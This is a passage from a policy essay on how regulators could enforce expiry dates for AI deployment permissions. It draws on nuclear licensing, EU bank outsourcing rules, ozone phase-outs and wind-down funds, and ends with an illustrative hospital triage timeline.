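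Sacks's accusation is a reason to examine who writes the tests and who can afford them, since a large company can pay for audits that might ruin a small one. It is a weaker argument against a statutory process. The administration he advises took Fable 5 off the market without one, so officials can evidently block a model without a statute, and having one would at least make them give reasons.

Expiry dates could favour large companies. Expensive renewals would suit providers that can afford them, and automatic continuation would suit those whose customers find it hardest to leave. A legislature worried about regulatory capture should therefore be as wary of automatic continuation as of expensive renewals.

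## What would make an expiry date enforceable?

An authority can enforce an expiry date more easily if stopping the deployment on that date would cause little disruption or expense. Most of the preparation has to happen months or years before the permission expires. A hospital can't find and test a second supplier in a week, and nobody can take back a model file that thousands of people have downloaded. Other industries already use most of the arrangements below, though rarely all together.

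| Arrangement | Who mostly pays | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Early renewal filing, with a deadline for the authority | Provider and authority | US nuclear licences |
| Limits on users or critical uses | Provider, in lost sales | Driverless taxis |
| No open weights during a provisional permission | Provider, and researchers who want the file | Some AI companies' staged releases |
| Tested second supplier | Deployer | EU banks |
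| Rehearsed exit | Deployer | EU banks |
| Closing to new users first | Provider | Cloud AI services, antivirus software |
| Reducing use in stages | Deployers | Ozone-damaging chemicals |
| Exemptions with their own end date | People exposed to the remaining risk | Ozone-damaging chemicals |
| Export of data and records | Provider | EU banks' technology suppliers |
| Money set aside for the wind-down | Provider, and its customers through prices | Nuclear reactors |

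### An answer before the date

The provider should have to file for renewal early, and the authority should have to answer before the permission ends. Only the first requirement applied to Indian Point. Its owner filed on time, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took eleven years to decide.

An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to replace its non-binding review schedules with fixed deadlines, including for licence renewals. It also required the commission to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, so that a slow review costs the regulator money. By March 2026, the NRC (2026) was reviewing the first applications for a second renewal under a 12-month limit. It finished its review of the Robinson plant in under 12 months, the fastest ever for a second renewal, and renewed 18 operating licences in a year, according to Power Magazine.

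Those results are good evidence that a regulator can work much faster when it has to, but they include only approvals, so they don't show whether a regulator in a hurry will refuse a bad application. The commission's staff have also shortened their environmental documents considerably, though they say the documents still meet every requirement.

Some decisions will still be late. Under EU pesticide law, the European Commission approves the active substance in a pesticide for up to 10 years, can renew the approval for up to 15, and can extend it temporarily if the renewal is delayed. In November 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not grant these extensions automatically or systematically, describing them as provisional and exceptional. Environmental groups had challenged extensions for three substances, including the weedkiller glyphosate, and the court annulled the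 Commission's refusals to reconsider (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025)).

PAN Europe, one of the groups, says in *EU Court severely limits the possibilities for the European Commission to extend* that each extension must match the real progress of the assessment. It says a six-year extension for the fungicide dimoxystrobin was illegal because the Commission had not worked out how much time it needed. An AI law could copy this rule by allowing one short extension, with published reasons that set out the remaining work. But the oldest of the three cases dated from 2022, so a court may take years to correct an extension that was too long.

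Providers may object that a fixed date deters investment. The length of the term seems to matter more than the existence of a date, since companies have spent billions on reactors with 40-year licences. But a one-year permission for an expensive hospital system would probably attract mainly firms that expect an extension. The authority can reduce this problem by setting a term long enough for a good product to recover its costs, and by publishing the renewal criteria at the start. An early renewal decision also helps, because a provider that learns in March that it must stop in June can avoid hiring and buying servers for the summer.

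### Keeping the deployment small enough to stop

While a permission is provisional, the authority can limit how many people use the system or what they use it for. Cruise's small fleet in San Francisco, for example, made its permits easier to suspend. In a hospital, the authority might limit the type of use, allowing an emergency department to use software to sort patients by urgency only if it always has a nurse on duty who can do the same job.

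A tight limit can also prevent the authority from learning what it needs to know. Suppose that software makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake, the authority needs results from about 30,000 patients. Utah's prescription pilot received 2,317 requests in nine months, which would give about a one-in-five chance of seeing one. A busy emergency department with 200 patients a day would reach 30,000 in five months. The authority should therefore set the limit a little above the number of cases it needs, which may still mean only a handful of hospitals.

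A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop its use, so a provisional permission could forbid publication until the authority makes the permission permanent. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers of the most advanced models to keep control over access, and to take particular care when a partner company holds the model file. They point out that a company that restricts its model when others don't may fall behind less careful competitors. A condition that applies to every permit holder would reduce that disadvantage.

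In 2019, OpenAI voluntarily held back the largest version of GPT-2 for about nine months while it released smaller ones. Two other researchers published their own copy of the large model before then. A ban on publication therefore preserves control over one model but can't keep the same abilities from appearing elsewhere. It also makes independent research harder, unless the provider gives researchers supervised access.

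### A second supplier that works

The most detailed exit rules apply to finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a European Union regulation, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025 and covers the technology they buy from outside companies. For each service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. It must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business or harming the service its clients receive.

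Before DORA took effect, banks could not easily end most of their critical outsourcing. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, collects their outsourcing records. According to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), 82% of the critical functions that banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so for about 78% of outsourced critical functions, banks could not easily do either. The data are from the end of 2023, so they can't show whether DORA has helped.

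Tuominen, a member of the ECB's supervisory board, reported in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (2026) that DORA had given supervisors a better view of banks' dependence on outside companies. But more than a year after the law took effect, some banks were still behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity. The ECB planned to check these gaps through inspections. If large banks with specialist staff and a full-time supervisor struggle with exit plans, most hospitals will too.

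Having two suppliers is also less safe than it looks if both products run on the same model. The ECB found that outsourcing contracts had four subcontractors on average, so a buyer may not know whether they do. A hospital should ask each supplier which model its product uses and when each permission the product depends on ends.

Under DORA, contracts for critical services must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves off it. As with the Data Act, that duty can't replace an expired authorization. An AI law would have to add a wind-down period, because otherwise the supplier may have promised months of service that it is no longer allowed to provide.

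### Rehearsing the exit

An untested plan may depend on a password that has changed or an employee who has left. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), from a European forum on financial regulation, calls for frequent drills that include senior managers and go beyond theory and compliance. The ECB's draft guide on outsourcing cloud services asked for exit plans with milestones, the tasks and skills required, and estimates of time and cost, according to DLA Piper's *New ECB Guidelines on Outsourcing Cloud Services*. It also asked banks to plan for a cloud company suspending or ending the service, which for the customer is much like an expired permission. The final guide of July 2025 also covers exit strategies but is not legally binding, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes final guide on outsourcing cloud services* (2025).

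Nobody has yet shown that rehearsals make exits from AI systems go better, and a rehearsal can cause the disruption it is supposed to prevent. Tuominen writes that a change to banks' IT was the root cause of 38% of the major incidents they reported in 2025. An organisation should therefore rehearse at a quiet time, on part of its work, with the old system ready to take over again.

Somebody also needs the authority to switch the system off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this in item 2.4 of the "Manage" part of its voluntary AI risk framework. Organisations should assign responsibility for bypassing or deactivating a system and make sure that the people responsible understand their role. NIST's *Manage* lists situations that may call for this, such as a system reaching the end of its lifetime, risks that exceed what the organisation will tolerate, and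 fixes that would not satisfy the law. It recommends that organisations:

- set the thresholds for switching off in advance and review them regularly;
- plan for backup systems;
- trace the effects on whatever feeds the system and whatever depends on it;
- preserve material for regulators and courts;
- decide what a corrected system must achieve before it returns.

NIST's list of situations doesn't include an expired permission, but an organisation can add it, and this trigger has the advantage of a known date. The framework's main weakness is that it is voluntary. NIST is also revising it.

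Australia's standard for government AI is more specific about the shutdown. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires an agency to define which components it will shut down or reuse, analyse the effects on its operations, and tell staff, partners and users about the schedule and the alternatives. But the standard puts this plan in the last stage of a system's life. If a system has an expiry date, the agency should write the plan before anyone uses the system, while it can still refuse to buy one it couldn't stop using. The standard also uses the word "must", but when the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced it, the agency only encouraged others to begin applying it.

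This work is hardest for small organisations. DORA lets firms take their size into account and exempts the smallest from writing an overall strategy for technology suppliers, but they still need exit plans. An AI law could do more by letting small clinics share a fallback. Ten clinics that use the same software could pay one team to test a replacement on a common set of cases, and each would then only need to check its own connections and staffing.

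### Shrinking use after the date

Once a permission has expired, the provider should first stop accepting new users, as Kaspersky had to in the United States and as some cloud companies do with old AI models. The limit should cover sites or volume of use as well as accounts, so that existing customers can't expand. The authority should count customers as of a date before it announces the closure, or providers will rush to sign up new ones.

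Next, existing use can fall in steps. Governments did this with methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries cut their supply by 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001 and 70% in 2003, and were supposed to end most uses in 2005. Governments could get exemptions for farmers who had no workable alternative, but they had to apply for a specific amount for a specific year, and the treaty's members decided. The United States received steadily smaller exemptions every year from 2005 to 2016, then stopped applying.

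So the staged exit worked, but it took more than a decade longer than planned. The yearly decisions probably helped shrink the exemptions, because farmers had to show each time that they still had no alternative. An exemption for a critical AI user should similarly cover one hospital or one task and end on its own date. It should also name the official who approved it, so that people know who allowed the system to stay on if a patient is harmed during that time.

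A named official can also abuse the power to grant exemptions and renewals by demanding favours unrelated to the system's safety. This concern is realistic, since two federal courts disagreed in 2026 about whether the US government had retaliated against Anthropic. An authority should therefore publish its criteria before the permission begins, attach only conditions related to the risks the permission covers, give written reasons and accept court review. Delay is harder to police, since an official can pressure a company just by not answering. The best protection against delay is a deadline for decisions, with consequences for the authority if it misses it.

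### Looking after the system until the last day

A slow wind-down can also be dangerous, because the provider's engineers may move on to other products while hospitals are still using the old one, and might leave newly discovered security flaws unfixed. The wind-down rules should require the provider to keep fixing flaws, watching for errors and reporting harm until the last user has left, but forbid new features that would attract more use. If the provider can't keep up this work, the authority should shorten the wind-down.

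Customers also need their records. DORA requires contracts to guarantee the return of a firm's data in an easily accessible format, including when the supplier becomes insolvent or closes down. The Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) *Statement 41* requires agencies to keep compliance records for future audits, but also to wipe servers and ensure no data remains in the cloud. For AI agents, the DTA also requires agencies to decommission each agent's memory and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. Deleting data too early could destroy records that must be kept, so staff should export the records, check that another system can open them, and only then delete the originals.

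A provider that is losing its market has little reason to pay for any of this, and a bankrupt provider can't. Nuclear regulators solve a similar problem by requiring owners to set money aside while a reactor is still earning money. US reactor owners usually keep it in a trust outside their own control and report on it to the NRC at least every two years, or every year as closure approaches. When Entergy sold Indian Point to the dismantling company Holtec in 2021, it also transferred the trust funds.

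The cost of winding down an AI system can be modest. Suppose a provider serves 40 hospitals under a four-year permission, and the hospitals pay nothing during a six-month wind-down. If servers, security fixes and support cost $100,000 a month, and data export and retraining cost $15,000 per hospital, the total is $1.2 million.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Running the service | 6 months × $100,000 | $600,000 |
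| Helping hospitals leave | 40 hospitals × $15,000 | $600,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,200,000** |
| Monthly payment into the fund | $1,200,000 ÷ 48 months | $25,000 |
| Share per hospital | $25,000 ÷ 40 | $625 a month |

These figures are invented, but they show the main weakness of such a fund. If the company failed after one year, the fund would hold only $300,000, so the authority would need a bank or insurer to guarantee the other $900,000. A small firm might find that guarantee expensive, although it would need a smaller one if it had fewer customers. Investments can also lose value. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the NRC asked the owners of 18 nuclear plants how they would make up expected shortfalls.

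A fund also makes it easier for the authority to refuse. When officials know that the money for an orderly exit already exists, it is harder to convince them that a stop would leave hospitals with the bill.

### A hospital triage system, month by month

Suppose the 40 hospitals use triage software, which sorts emergency patients by urgency. It runs on the provider's servers, and its permission ends on 1 June 2030. The law requires the authority to decide on renewal three months earlier and allows a six-month wind-down if the permission ends. The table follows one hospital, St Anne's, which sees 200 emergency patients a day. The middle column assumes the authority refuses to renew.

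| Date | Action | If the renewal decision is late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2029 | Provider applies for renewal and submits its safety results. St Anne's lists everything that depends on the software. | Not yet due |
| 1 September 2029 | Authority confirms that the application is complete. St Anne's signs a standby contract with a second supplier. | If the authority doesn't reply, the application counts as complete. |
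| 1 December 2029 | St Anne's holds a one-day exit drill and tests the second system on past cases. | Not yet due |
| 1 March 2030 | Authority refuses renewal and gives reasons. Provider stops accepting new hospitals. | Provider stops accepting new hospitals. Authority stops charging fees and publishes the remaining work and a new date. |
| 1 May 2030 | St Anne's exports its records and repeats the drill. Hospitals that need an exemption apply. | St Anne's prepares as if the answer will be no. |
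| 1 June 2030 | Permission ends. The 40 hospitals may continue at their current volume. | Same |
| 1 August 2030 | Hospitals stop using the software on weekdays during the day. | Head of the authority may postpone this step once, to 1 October, with published reasons. |
| 1 October 2030 | Hospitals without an exemption stop using it entirely. | After a postponement, this step moves to 1 November. |
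| 1 December 2030 | Exemptions end. Provider switches the software off, deletes patient data and recovers any money left in the fund. | Same date, with or without a decision |

The December drill and the test on past cases reveal different faults. In a drill with 200 patients, St Anne's has a 98% chance of seeing a problem that affects one patient in 50, such as a missing connection to the records system, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. To find rare mistakes, the hospital has to run the second system on thousands of old cases and compare its ratings with what happened to the patients.

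The first reduction applies to weekdays because that is when the most senior staff are there to deal with problems. Nights are harder, so a small rural hospital with one triage nurse overnight might get an exemption that covers only nights, ends on 1 December and names the official who granted it. Hospitals should send the authority their drill results with their applications, so that it can tell a hospital that can't manage without the software from one that would prefer not to.

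If the authority approves the renewal late, say on 15 August, St Anne's can return to full use. The hospital should first check that the software still works with its other systems, in line with NIST's advice to set criteria for bringing a system back. By then the provider will have lost more than five months of new sales because the authority was slow. The prospect of that loss gives the provider a good reason to apply early and to complain about any delay after 1 March.

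In the harshest outcome, the authority never decides and a safe system shuts down on 1 December. The provider would have had nine months after the missed deadline to ask a court to order a decision, but courts can be slow too. A continuation rule would avoid this, but hospitals would then have less reason to pay for drills and a second supplier.
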